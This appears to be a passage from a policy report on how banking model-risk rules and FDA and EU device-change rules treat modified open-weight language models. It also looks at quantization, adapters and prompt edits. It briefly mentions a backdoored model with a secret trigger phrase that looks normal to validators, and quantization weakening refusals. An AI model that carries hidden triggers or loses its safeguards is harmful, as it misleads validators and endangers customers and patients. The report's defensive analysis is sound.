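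The OCC's framework for bank examiners creates no new obligations. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC doesn't expect banks to use it to assess their own systems or risk management. Banks will probably read it anyway, because it shows what examiners may ask. An examiner could use it to decide to investigate the assistant's provenance, but could not fault the bank simply for departing from the framework.

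Quartz (2026) reported in June that examiners were already applying existing tools for model risk, outside vendors and consumer protection to banks' AI. They asked whether AI tools were using information without authorization, which is a risk with any document search. Banks also had to show how they would separate themselves from a vendor whose system had been compromised.

### Senior accountability and small changes in Britain

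The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, published *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23) in 2023, and it took effect in May 2024. Its principles apply to banks, building societies and certain investment firms with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. Other firms may choose to follow them. The PRA's definition of a model allows qualitative output, so it can include a model that writes text.

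In Britain, certain senior managers are personally accountable to regulators for their part of the business. The PRA expects each bank to give one or more of them overall responsibility for managing model risk and to record this in their formal statement of responsibilities. The owner of each model remains accountable for having it validated, monitored and correctly recorded. At the hypothetical bank, a senior manager would be accountable for the process that approves changes, and the assistant's owner would have to make sure that a new system prompt went through it.

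Each bank sets its own criteria for which model changes are material. Its policies must cover the validation, independent review, approval and monitoring of material changes. The bank should also compare the outputs of the original and changed models with what happened, which the PRA calls parallel outcomes analysis. With a credit model, the bank can wait to see which borrowers repay. A conversation has no clear outcome like this, so the bank would have to rely on evidence such as complaints or staff reviews.

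Reviewers can give a minor change less attention than a major one. The PRA also expects periodic revalidation, usually less detailed than the original validation, to check whether earlier findings still hold. The bank may then keep the findings, update them or repeat the validation.

SS1/23 calls for testing when material changes build up over time in "dynamic" models, which adjust themselves as new data arrive. The bank's assistant is not dynamic, because its weights and prompt stay the same until someone edits them. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) took a broader view at two meetings with 21 firms in October 2025, which it describes in *The PRA holds model risk management roundtable on artificial intelligence* (2025). Its slides, *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), recommend tracking changes too small to be material on their own, so that a model's behaviour doesn't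 drift without oversight. The slides present the PRA's current thinking and do not amend SS1/23.

Suppose the bank treats a change as material if it raises the rate of harmful answers by at least one percentage point. It then makes six edits to the prompt, each of which raises the rate by 0.4 points. No single edit is material, but together they raise the rate from 1% to 3.4%. Using the formula given earlier, the bank would need about 11,600 messages for each version to detect the first edit's effect, but only about 580 to detect the combined effect of all six. This is another reason to compare new versions with the one first approved, as recommended earlier.

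The PRA also suggested that firms define clear, measurable triggers for revalidation and link them to their risk appetite, the amount of risk the board will accept. It had found that firms usually said monitoring depended on a model's importance but rarely put numbers in their policies. Six months between checks may be too long for a model that adjusts itself. Because AI models can deteriorate abruptly, the PRA advised firms to consider having a pre-approved fallback model and, for extreme cases, a kill switch. The hypothetical bank could keep its last approved configuration as the fallback.

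The PRA also found problems in how firms apply their own rules. One firm's policy, for example, classed every AI model as at least moderately complex, but its inventory listed some as simple. The PRA also warned that firms often test models on clean, carefully selected data and then use them in much messier conditions. A test of the bank's assistant might consist of well-written questions, while a distressed customer may send several confused messages and mention the danger only in the last.

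A firm can also underestimate its risk by rating each use of the same technique separately. If the bank used the vendor's model to answer customers, summarise complaints and draft letters, one flaw could affect all three uses. In their guidance, US regulators likewise ask banks to consider the combined risk from models that share assumptions, data or methods.

### Review and approval in Canada

OSFI's Guideline E-23 is the most explicit about modifications. It will apply to all federally regulated financial institutions in Canada, including insurers. During consultation, some asked whether they could exclude low-risk uses of generative AI, such as summarising documents with ChatGPT. OSFI replied that its principles don't vary with the type of algorithm, and left institutions to rate the risk of each use.

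Besides the owner, reviewer and approver described earlier, the guideline defines a developer, who designs, tests and documents the model. The owner may also be the developer, but the review must be independent of development. At the hypothetical bank, the team that quantized the model and wrote its prompt could also own the assistant, as long as somebody else reviewed it. The approver, often a committee, would then decide whether the bank could use it.

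According to OSFI, the following events should prompt a review:

- development of a new model
- modification of a model, including changes to its algorithms, parameters or supporting operational components
- a breach of the limits set for its performance
- a significant change in its data
- a scheduled periodic review

Fine-tuning and quantization change a model's parameters, so they clearly count as modifications. The guideline doesn't name system prompts or document retrieval, but both could reasonably count as supporting operational components. The model owner has to explain why a modification is necessary, and OSFI told institutions they should get approval before implementing it. Institutions should also monitor version updates to any outside software or models that their own models depend on.

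OSFI allows more flexibility than a literal reading of this, which would require a review after every small edit to the prompt. The depth of a review depends on the model's risk rating, and institutions set their own criteria for material modifications. But the rating applies to the model as a whole, whereas the PRA also lets reviewers consider the size of the change. A bank that rated its assistant high-risk would need a policy that distinguished a new prompt from new weights, or every edit could lead to a full review.

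Before a model goes live, the bank should confirm that it works as expected in the production environment, the systems that serve customers. This requirement is useful for language models because earlier experiments showed that cache settings and serving software can alter a model's answers. OSFI also expects institutions to keep a retired model and its documentation for a time, as a benchmark or fallback. An inventory entry should include the model's version, data sources, approved uses, known limitations and any other models it depends on.

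Institutions must rate the risk of externally developed models themselves, because the developer's rating may not reflect the risk to the institution. The hypothetical vendor might consider its model low-risk after testing it on routine account questions, but the bank uses it with customers who are behind on their mortgages and should rate it for that use.

OSFI turned down several requests to relax the rules for outside models. Institutions wanted a grace period to validate a vendor's update after it went live, since they often can't control when updates arrive. OSFI refused, although an institution may have an exceptions policy that permits limited and specific uses before validation is complete. OSFI also made no allowance for vendors that refuse to provide documentation.

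The lack of a grace period is a bigger problem for users of closed models than for a bank with its own copy of an open-weight model, because the bank can finish validating an update before installing it.

### Weights without a supplier

The rules for outside models generally assume a supplier that can answer questions and sign a contract. In the United States, the main text is joint guidance on third-party relationships from June 2023. Tyche Consulting, a consultancy for financial firms, advises banks to manage models they build or tune as model risk, and models they access through a vendor as third-party risk. The hypothetical assistant belongs in both groups because the bank bought a model and then altered it. The third-party guidance may soon change, as US agencies have proposed a new version. They extended the comment period on 13 November 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies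 extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026).

The hypothetical bank does have a supplier, the vendor. The bank can ask which conversations the vendor used for training and how the model's safety scores changed, and it can require notice of new versions. But the vendor probably cannot describe the trillions of tokens that the developer used, and the bank has no contract with the developer. Bankers call a supplier's supplier a fourth party. When institutions asked OSFI how to deal with fourth parties, it added no special rules. It replied that a review should include any models that feed into the third party's product, and that each institution must decide whether the risk is acceptable.

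If the bank had downloaded the developer's weights directly, it might have no supplier to question at all. The table compares the two situations.

| What supervisors expect | Model from a vendor under contract | Weights the bank downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the design and development data | The bank can ask, but the vendor may withhold details | The bank has only what the developer published |
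| Establish that validation met the bank's own standards | The bank can request test records and make further tests a condition of the contract | The bank has to run the tests itself |
| Validate an update before using it | The bank may depend on the vendor for notice | The bank chooses when to install it |
| Check that the model remains fit for purpose | The bank monitors results and asks about changes | The bank monitors results from a model it can keep fixed |
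| Prepare for a serious fault | The bank can negotiate support and an exit plan | The bank can restore an old version, but has to find or make any repair |

A bank without a supplier can still satisfy much of the guidance by treating the model as its own and validating it in-house. The US agencies accept that comparing a model with others may be more practical than assessing the theory behind it. When asked about vendors that keep their training data secret, OSFI replied that institutions should have controls to assess whether the product responds appropriately. Both positions allow a bank to base much of its validation on the model's outputs, which it can test as thoroughly as it likes when it holds the weights.

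Testing outputs can't fully replace knowing how a model was made. Qi and colleagues' model with a secret phrase, described earlier, would have looked almost normal to a validator who didn't know the phrase. Records of the training data might have revealed the phrase, or at least raised suspicion. A bank that knows less about where its weights came from is left with more uncertainty, even after the model has passed every test.

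The PRA's SS1/23 sets different documentation standards for models that a firm develops and models that it gets from a vendor. For a model the firm develops, an independent expert should be able to understand how it works and replicate the estimation of its parameters. Nobody at a bank could replicate the training of a 70-billion-parameter model. For a vendor's model, the documents need only be detailed enough for the firm to validate its own use. A bank could meet this second standard for an open-weight model, but SS1/23 was not written for models that have a developer and no vendor.

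### Harm to customers and harm to the bank

Bank supervisors are mainly concerned with the safety and soundness of banks, which affects how much attention a model's safety behaviour gets. SR 26-2 defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. If the assistant overlooks a customer's mention of suicide, the customer may suffer terrible harm, but the failure would count under this definition only if it also cost the bank money, for example through a lawsuit or lost business.

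A bank that rated the assistant only by the money at stake could therefore find it immaterial and exempt it from most checks. The British and Canadian texts reduce this danger somewhat. The PRA counts breaches of the law and damage to a firm's reputation among the consequences of model risk, and suggests the number of customers as one measure of a model's importance. OSFI lists effects on customers as a factor in risk ratings. The OCC's framework also mentions effects on customers and whether a decision is reversible, which is a useful test for an assistant that may talk to people in crisis.

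Even so, none of these texts specifies a safety test for a customer assistant. A validator could follow them closely and measure only whether the assistant gives correct information about repayments. Consumer protection law may require more, but it usually covers how the bank treats its customers and gives little guidance on testing a language model.

### Are the existing principles enough?

In late 2025, the Bank of England held three roundtables, one each for large international banks, other banks and insurers. Most participants saw no need yet for detailed AI-specific rules, and several praised SS1/23 as a pragmatic way to adopt AI responsibly. Regulated firms have an interest in avoiding extra rules, so their approval is weak evidence that the current ones protect customers.

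In the same discussions, several participants thought that the traditional approach to validation would not be sustainable in its current form as generative and agentic AI spread. That approach focuses on how a model turns inputs into outputs, which is no longer practical or fully effective for complex models. The participants wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what the whole system can do. This is compatible with support for SS1/23, whose general principles leave room for different methods, but it would greatly change what validators do.

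Participants also questioned how much protection a "human in the loop", a person who checks the AI's output, can provide once systems act on their own. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body, have similar doubts and consider it more important to retain overall accountability. For the hypothetical bank, this means the senior manager would still have to know how well the assistant works, even if staff glanced at each reply.

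Negotiations with AI providers also caused delays, because the providers often didn't know what regulated firms need. Several participants suggested that the Bank of England bring financial and technology firms together to agree minimum standards for providers. Such standards could require vendors to disclose how they had modified a model, but they would help less when a bank downloads weights from a developer with no interest in selling to banks.

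Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that US examiners already have tools to make sure AI systems operate safely. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* defends the flexibility of SR 26-2, arguing that nobody can fully validate a model whose behaviour evolves after deployment and whose uses depend on the ingenuity of its users. It adds that a contract with a provider is only part of managing the risk. The point about evolving behaviour applies less to open-weight models, since a bank can keep its copy fixed, although what customers write and what staff use the model for can still change.

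Critics object that the agencies removed a framework and put nothing in its place. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that SR 11-7 suited older statistical models and that applying it rigidly to language models was slowing careful deployment, but argues that examiners will keep asking questions, and banks no longer know which answers are acceptable. State attorneys general have taken their concerns to Congress. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) contrasts their position with that of the federal agencies, which spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance. The OCC's November framework now gives banks some idea of what examiners will ask but still doesn't tell them which answers would be acceptable.

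The established principles provide much of what the hypothetical bank needs, including an owner, an independent reviewer and new tests after a material change. Their weakness is that each bank largely decides for itself which changes are material. A technology department could easily regard quantization as a way to save money on hardware, since the model's name and purpose stay the same and its ordinary answers may be just as good. But its refusals may have weakened sharply, as Kadadekar's tests showed. If the bank's policy treats quantization as routine maintenance, the validator may never review the change.

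## How do medical device rules control changes to an AI product?

Banks largely decide for themselves which changes to a model are material, but for medical devices US law sets the threshold, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorise any change above it. A manufacturer can get this authorisation in advance with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which lists future changes and the tests each one must pass. For a product built on an open-weight model, a PCCP could probably cover new adapters, a 4-bit version and some edits to the system prompt. But the FDA has not yet issued guidance on generative AI devices, so nobody can be sure what it would accept.

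### When software counts as a medical device

Under US law, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. The law excludes some software. For tools that support clinical decisions, the FDA considers whether the software supports a professional's judgement or replaces it, and whether the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

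The same weights can therefore be part of a device in one product and ordinary software in another. A tool that corrects the spelling in a hospital's letters is probably not a device, but a tool built on the same weights and sold for deciding which patients with chest pain need urgent care almost certainly is. The hospital's assistant in the hypothetical chain, which drafts replies for staff, falls between the two. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency's latest paper doesn't help developers decide whether their product is a device.

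Device law makes one manufacturer responsible for a defined product with a stated intended use. The manufacturer collects the evidence, applies for authorisation, writes the labelling and investigates complaints. A developer that releases a general-purpose model and makes no medical claims for it would not normally have these duties. A vendor that turns the model into a triage product is the manufacturer of that product, and is responsible for faults in the original weights as well as in its own work.

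Most devices that need FDA review go through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already on the market. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to demonstrate safety and effectiveness directly.

### Which software changes need a new submission

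For a device with 510(k) clearance, the manufacturer must make a new submission if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or is a major change to the intended use. The rule for devices with premarket approval is broader and covers any change that affects safety or effectiveness, with some exceptions. If a change falls below the threshold, the manufacturer documents it and proceeds.

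The word "could" means that the manufacturer has to consider what might go wrong, not just what already has. The FDA's 2017 guidance on software changes to cleared devices turns the rule into a series of questions. A manufacturer generally doesn't need a new submission if it is only strengthening cybersecurity or restoring the device to its cleared specification. Otherwise, it needs one if the answer to any of these questions is yes:

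- Does the change create or alter a risk of significant harm that the cleared device does not effectively control?
- Does it call for a new or different safeguard against significant harm?
- Could it significantly affect clinical functions or performance directly tied to the intended use?

The manufacturer compares the changed product with the version the FDA last cleared, so a series of small changes can eventually require a submission. This resembles the earlier advice to compare each new model with the first one approved.

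Quantization shows how these questions apply to a language model. In Twagirayezu and Mitra's small test, a 4-bit model did worse on emergency referrals while its overall score barely changed. A manufacturer of triage software would find it hard to answer no to the third question without testing its own 4-bit copy. But the manufacturer answers the questions itself, and the FDA may not see its reasoning until an inspection or a later submission.

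### What a change control plan contains

The FDA proposed PCCPs in a 2019 discussion paper and, as Covington notes, authorised the first ones as early as 2020. In December 2022, Congress gave them an explicit legal basis for all kinds of devices. The FDA finalised its guidance on AI devices in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) and issued a new version under the same title (2025) the following August. The 2025 version applies to all three routes to market. It has the same three parts as the 2024 text, which explains each in detail.

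The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change and the reason for it. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The description also covers how often updates are expected and whether a person or the software itself will make them. It should specify whether all customers will get the same version or some sites will get their own.

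Suitable changes are meant to maintain or improve safety or effectiveness. They include retraining on new data of the same type, accepting new inputs or hardware, and improving performance for a patient subgroup the device already covers. The device must keep its intended use. In one FDA example, the plan for software that analyses images of skin lesions allows the manufacturer to add smartphones whose cameras meet a set standard. The manufacturer could add two such phones without a new submission, but not a heat-sensing camera. A version for patients instead of healthcare providers would also need a new submission, because it would bring risks that the plan did not address.

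The second part, the modification protocol, sets out how the manufacturer will make and test each change.

| Part of the protocol | What the manufacturer describes |
|---|---|
| Data management | How it will collect new data, decide the correct answers and keep test data away from the developers |
| Retraining | Which parts of the model may change, by what method, and what triggers retraining |
| Performance evaluation | The measurements, statistical tests and pass marks for each change |
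| Update procedures | How it will install the change, inform users and monitor the results |

Test data should generally come from different sites than the training data. The manufacturer compares each modified device with both the original and the most recent version. If the modified device fails the test, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the change. It may run the test again only if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan.

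The FDA's patient monitor example uses the kind of non-inferiority test described earlier. The manufacturer wants to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. It must show that false alarms fall significantly and that the monitor's ability to detect a deteriorating patient stays within a fixed margin of the original's.

The last part is the impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of each change and explains how the tests keep those risks under control. It also has to cover how the changes affect one another and the combined effect of making them all. This matters for language models because an adapter and quantization can cause harm in combination even if each is harmless alone.

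### Labelling and departures from the plan

The FDA advises manufacturers to state on the label that a device has an authorised plan, so that users know an update may change how it performs. After each change, the manufacturer updates the label with a summary of current performance, the data it used and how it made the change. The label should leave out changes the manufacturer has not yet made, because they could mislead users. A public summary should describe the planned changes, the tests and the required results, but leave out trade secrets.

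These details would help the hospital tell whether its own tests still apply. The FDA also suggests that manufacturers consider whether users can read the new label before an update or decline the update. A hospital that could decline an update would have time to repeat its tests before installing it.

Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the current guidance also explains when a change still requires a new submission. The 2024 text is strict about this. In one example, a manufacturer's plan allows it to retrain software that recommends ventilator settings, but the manufacturer needs a new submission because it uses a different standard for determining the correct answers.

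A device that departs from its plan is generally considered "adulterated" and "misbranded" under the law, which makes it unlawful to sell across state lines. The FDA can ask a court to order its seizure or stop its sale. A manufacturer doesn't violate the plan by skipping a listed change or by making a minor change that doesn't need a submission. Changing the plan itself generally requires a submission.

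Another rule limits gradual decline from one product to the next. A company that uses a device with a PCCP as its predicate must compare its own product with the version of that device that existed before any changes under the plan. The modified version can become a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

### A triage product built on open weights

Suppose the vendor in the hypothetical chain builds a triage product on the 70-billion-parameter model. The product reads patients' messages, moves urgent ones to the top of a nurse's queue and drafts replies for the nurse to check. The FDA clears it with 16-bit weights, one adapter and one system prompt, and authorises a PCCP for changes to all three.

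The cleared version misses 4% of messages that contain a danger sign, and the plan allows this rate to rise by at most two percentage points. The vendor tests the old and new versions on the same messages. If 2% of messages with danger signs are missed only by the old version and another 2% only by the new one, a new version that is truly no worse has an 80% chance of passing with about 620 such messages. With separate sets of messages, the vendor would need about 1,190 for each version.

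The table shows invented results for three changes, each compared with the cleared version on 620 messages. The fifth column gives the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval, which has to stay below two points.

| Change | Newly missed | Newly caught | Change in miss rate (points) | Upper limit (points) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New adapter | 8 | 19 | −1.8 | −0.4 | Pass |
| 4-bit version | 12 | 9 | +0.5 | +1.7 | Pass |
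| Prompt asking for shorter replies | 20 | 9 | +1.8 | +3.2 | Fail |

The prompt fails even though its measured rise is less than two points, because the data don't rule out a larger one.

A new adapter is the easiest of the three to write into a plan, since retraining on new data of the same kind is the FDA's first type of suitable change. The plan would specify the exact base weights by their digital fingerprint, the source of the new messages, the training method and the range of settings. The vendor would have to test every adapter it planned to release, because the same training recipe can produce models that differ in safety. The tests should also include harmful requests and subjects outside the training data, where fine-tuning can cause unexpected damage. A plan could hardly cover a future base model from the developer, because the vendor would have to describe weights that don't exist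 yet.

The 4-bit version involves no retraining and comes closest to the FDA's second type of change, which includes compatibility with new hardware. The plan would have to name the method, calibration text, serving software and cache precision rather than just say "a 4-bit version", because different methods can have very different effects on refusals. The vendor would then test the exact file on emergencies, dosing questions and harmful requests, and check the quality of its ordinary replies. The tests would have to show that the product remained as safe and effective as before, because lower costs alone would not make the change suitable for a PCCP.

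The system prompt is the hardest to include, because the vendor could replace it with almost anything. A workable plan might lock the safety instructions and allow edits only to tone, length and local phone numbers. Even a request for shorter replies could be risky, as the prompt in the table shows, so the tests would have to cover the whole task, including how often the product wrongly marks routine messages as urgent. If each hospital had its own prompt, the plan would also have to state which local conditions justified the differences. A prompt that made the product answer patients directly would be outside the plan, like the patient version of the skin lesion software.

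The adapter and the 4-bit version passed separately, but the vendor would still have to test them together before releasing both. The vendor should also be careful about reusing its 620 messages. The FDA asks manufacturers that reuse test data how they will avoid learning too much about its contents. A fresh set of messages for the final test would be safer, as it would be for the choice among the bank's 60 configurations.

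### Software the manufacturer did not write

A PCCP works alongside the manufacturer's quality system, which is its set of procedures for designing, buying, testing and changing products. Since February 2026, the FDA's quality rules have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485. It requires manufacturers to evaluate suppliers, check what they buy, and assess whether any change they learn of in a purchased component affects the device. These duties are written for manufacturers that can make an agreement with their supplier. A manufacturer that has only downloaded a model's weights has to rely on its own checks.

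IEC 62304 is the main international standard for developing and maintaining medical device software. It defines "software of unknown provenance", or SOUP, as software that was not developed for use in a medical device, or that lacks adequate records of how it was developed. Downloaded weights appear to meet both descriptions. The standard lets manufacturers use SOUP, with duties that depend on how much harm a failure could cause. The table compares what these duties might involve for an ordinary software library and for model weights.

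| Duty | Ordinary library | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the component | Record its name, maker and version | Also record a fingerprint, since files with the same name can differ |
| Specify what it must do | Define its functions and performance | Define measurable behaviour, such as recognising danger signs |
| Specify what it needs to run | Name the operating system and hardware | Also name the serving software and numerical precision |
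| Review known faults | Read the maker's list of bugs | Read the model's documentation and published safety research |
| Plan for updates | Decide whether to install a patch | Decide whether to adopt new weights, then retrain the adapter and test again |

The fourth duty is difficult because developers of language models seldom publish anything like a list of bugs. A fault in a software library also usually has an identifiable cause in the code that somebody can fix, whereas a model's tendency to overlook chest pain is spread across billions of weights, and retraining to correct it may change other behaviour.

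The vendor can reduce its dependence on the model by using conventional software for some safety functions. For example, a program could mark any message that mentions chest pain as urgent, regardless of the model's output. It would miss unusual wording, but an adapter or a new prompt could not weaken it. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes a more thorough version of this approach in UpDoc, a device the FDA cleared in December 2025. UpDoc uses a language model for conversation, while its underlying protocol follows fixed rules.

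### The European approach

In the European Union, manufacturers of all but the lowest-risk devices deal with notified bodies, organisations that governments designate to assess products. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, if a notified body has individually assessed a device's technical documentation, the manufacturer needs its approval for changes that could affect the device's safety, performance or conditions of use. As in the United States, the requirement depends on a change's possible effects, but the regulation has no equivalent of the PCCP.

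The regulation's transitional rules let a device certified under the older directives stay on the market until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on its risk class, if its manufacturer makes no "significant change" to its design or intended purpose. Guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group counts a change to an algorithm as significant, but not the correction of an error that poses no safety risk. A new adapter would probably count as significant. Quantization is less clear, because it keeps the algorithm the same but changes nearly all of the model's weights.

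### The FDA's position on generative AI

The FDA wrote its PCCP guidance mainly with machine learning in mind, because most of the plans it had reviewed involved models that learn from data. The published examples are monitors, ventilators and imaging software, whose outputs are much easier to score than free text. On 18 August 2026, the agency released a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which states that it is neither guidance nor a change in policy.

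According to Arnold & Porter, the paper recognises that such devices can change through their models, prompts, retrieval and guardrails. The FDA is considering several levels of control, from recording a change in the manufacturer's quality system to requiring authorisation before each change, with PCCPs as one option. It has asked the public which level should apply to which changes. The vendor therefore doesn't yet know whether it could just record a prompt edit in its own files or would need to have the edit covered by an authorised PCCP.

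The paper is clearer about what manufacturers should test. Innolitics quotes it as proposing to evaluate "the final user-facing device, as configured", and not the foundation model (the general-purpose model on which a device is built) alone. In this report's terms, the manufacturer would test a configuration. The proposed tests cover ten areas. Several would suit the triage product, including recognising emergencies as a conversation develops, answering reworded questions consistently and understanding people with different dialects or levels of literacy. Missing an emergency and sending everyone to hospital would both count as failures. After a change, the manufacturer could repeat the tests that the device passed before it went on sale.

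The FDA also asks how device makers should detect updates to another developer's foundation model. A vendor that keeps its own copy of the weights avoids most of this problem, but may know little about how the developer trained them. The paper suggests that developers could voluntarily give the agency a confidential file on a model, including the origin of its training data and its known failures in healthcare. Device makers could refer to this file with the developer's permission. As Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes, the file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to prove its own product safe and effective. A developer with no medical customers would have little reason to submit one.

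The most contentious proposal is to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this. It argues that a study before launch tests one version on one group of people, while monitoring can reveal failures that nobody predicted. The firm helps companies get AI devices cleared, so it would benefit from lighter requirements before launch. Monitoring finds some failures only after they have reached patients, and a missed emergency may never appear in the product's records.

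Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, doubts that the FDA would readily make this trade, because the agency has been reluctant to use earlier guidance that allowed something similar. Lenz also points out that manufacturers normally derive their pass marks from a specification of what the device must do, but the FDA does not explain in the paper how to write one for a product whose answers vary. Before any test in the triage product's PCCP could have a pass mark, somebody would have to decide how many danger signs the product may miss.

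RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports in *GenAI* that the FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the comments came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies. Covington thinks formal policy could take months or years, and that manufacturers may meanwhile have to infer it from the FDA's decisions on individual products, as they did with the first PCCPs. Manufacturers have few of these decisions to learn from. In September, MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. UpDoc's clearance seems to contradict this, although a cleared device is not necessarily on sale.

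## What happens when a hospital alters a model itself?

A change control plan covers only the manufacturer's changes, not a hospital's. Under US rules, the consequences of a hospital altering a model depend on what it started with. If it significantly changes a cleared device, it takes on a manufacturer's duties. If it builds a tool from open weights for its own patients, the tool may qualify for an exemption for clinical decision support, but the law is unsettled for tools that don't qualify. A general model that only drafts or summarises text is usually outside device law, so the hospital largely decides how much testing to do.

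### Altering a cleared device

Suppose the hospital buys the vendor's triage product, which the FDA cleared with 16-bit weights, and quantizes it to 4 bits. The FDA's *Remanufacturing of Medical Devices* (2024) separates servicing, which restores a device to its maker's specifications, from remanufacturing, which significantly changes a finished device's performance, safety specifications or intended use. Federal regulations treat a remanufacturer as a manufacturer. The FDA classifies organisations by what they do to a device, whatever they call themselves, so a hospital's engineers could become remanufacturers without intending to.

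Most of the guidance concerns physical equipment such as endoscopes and wheelchairs, for which the FDA recommends a flowchart and a risk assessment. The FDA doesn't recommend this method for software, because traditional statistics can't give the probability of a software failure. It lists software activities that generally aren't remanufacturing and says other software changes likely are. The table applies this approach to the triage product.

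| What the hospital does | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Installs an update that the vendor supplies | Not remanufacturing |
| Returns to a previous configuration | Not remanufacturing |
| Backs up data, collects logs or manages user accounts | Not remanufacturing |
| Edits the prompt with the vendor's authorisation, keeping the product within its specifications | Not remanufacturing |
| Rewrites the prompt without authorisation | Probably remanufacturing |
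| Quantizes the weights or loads its own adapter | Probably remanufacturing |

Two of the FDA's examples resemble changes a hospital might make to a language model, though none of the examples involves one. Adapting a device's software to run on Linux instead of Windows is remanufacturing, because it brings new risks and may weaken existing safeguards. Replacing the software that runs the model resembles this change. Adding a feature that lets a remote technician control the device is also remanufacturing, and giving the model a tool for changing appointments resembles that.

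A hospital that thinks its change is insignificant can record its reasons in enough detail for an FDA investigator to follow them. For the 4-bit copy, the best evidence would be the same kind of non-inferiority test the vendor would run under its own plan. The hospital also has to consider the combined effect of its changes. In one example, sharpening a surgical drill once isn't remanufacturing, but repeated sharpening becomes remanufacturing when it wears away so much of the coating that the drill cuts badly.

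Improvements also count as changes, so a hospital that strengthened the model's refusals with a patch like Han and Takahashi's could become a manufacturer. Such a patch can make the model safer, but it can also make it refuse harmless requests more often, so someone needs to check the result.

A remanufacturer generally has the same duties as the original maker. It must register with the FDA, list the device, report serious incidents, run a quality system and meet the labelling rules. Depending on the device and the change, it may also need a new marketing authorisation. A hospital that only wants to save money on graphics cards would probably do better to ask the vendor for a tested 4-bit version.

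### The exemption for decision support

A hospital that starts from open weights has no cleared device to alter, so it must work out whether its tool is a device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes decision support software from the definition of a device if it meets four criteria. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January to replace a version from earlier that month, explains how the agency interprets these criteria. The table applies them to the hypothetical hospital's assistant, assuming that it both drafts a reply and suggests next steps to a nurse.

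| The software must | The hospital's assistant |
|---|---|
| Not process medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests or sensors | Typed messages are acceptable, but a photograph of a rash or a stream of glucose readings is not |
| Display, analyse or print medical information | Symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines qualify |
| Support a healthcare professional's decision | Suggestions to a nurse may qualify, but advice sent straight to a patient does not |
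| Let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation | The nurse needs to see the basis and have time to check it |

The 2026 revision relaxes the third criterion in practice. The FDA still considers software a device if it gives one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. But it no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, a tool could recommend a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

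Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA doesn't define how developers should judge whether a single recommendation is "clinically appropriate". DLA Piper (2026) adds that the agency can withdraw this leniency for a product or a whole category if it later decides that controls are necessary. A hospital relying on this leniency would therefore have less regulatory certainty than one whose tool met all four criteria.

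The exemption does not cover emergencies. Software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble can benefit from the new policy, but software that predicts an event in the next 24 hours cannot. The FDA reasons that a professional making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation.

The hospital most needs the assistant to notice when a request for a repeat prescription mentions chest pain, but alerting the nurse to it is also the function most likely to make the assistant a medical device. Removing the alert to stay within the exemption would make the assistant more dangerous. The FDA assesses each function of a product separately, so the hospital could combine exempt drafting software with a regulated alert.

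The fourth criterion is hard to meet with downloaded weights. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling describe the data behind the recommendations, so that professionals can judge whether patients like theirs are represented. The hospital cannot describe data that the developer never disclosed. The agency accepts other approaches, and the hospital could instead display the passage from a clinical guideline that supports each suggestion. But An and colleagues found that a model given documents may still add details from its training, so the displayed passage may not be the real basis for the suggestion.

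The exemption covers only support for professionals, so sending the assistant's replies directly to patients would remove it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the FDA gave a patient-facing generative AI application from RecovryAI a "breakthrough" designation in March 2026. The designation speeds up the agency's review of a device but doesn't authorise its sale.

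### Tools made for a hospital's own patients

If the assistant doesn't qualify for the exemption, the hospital may still argue that the FDA has no authority to regulate a tool the hospital doesn't sell. Health Law Advisor's *FDA Oversight of AI Software Developed by Health Care Providers*, an analysis by lawyers at Epstein Becker Green, sets out the arguments on each side.

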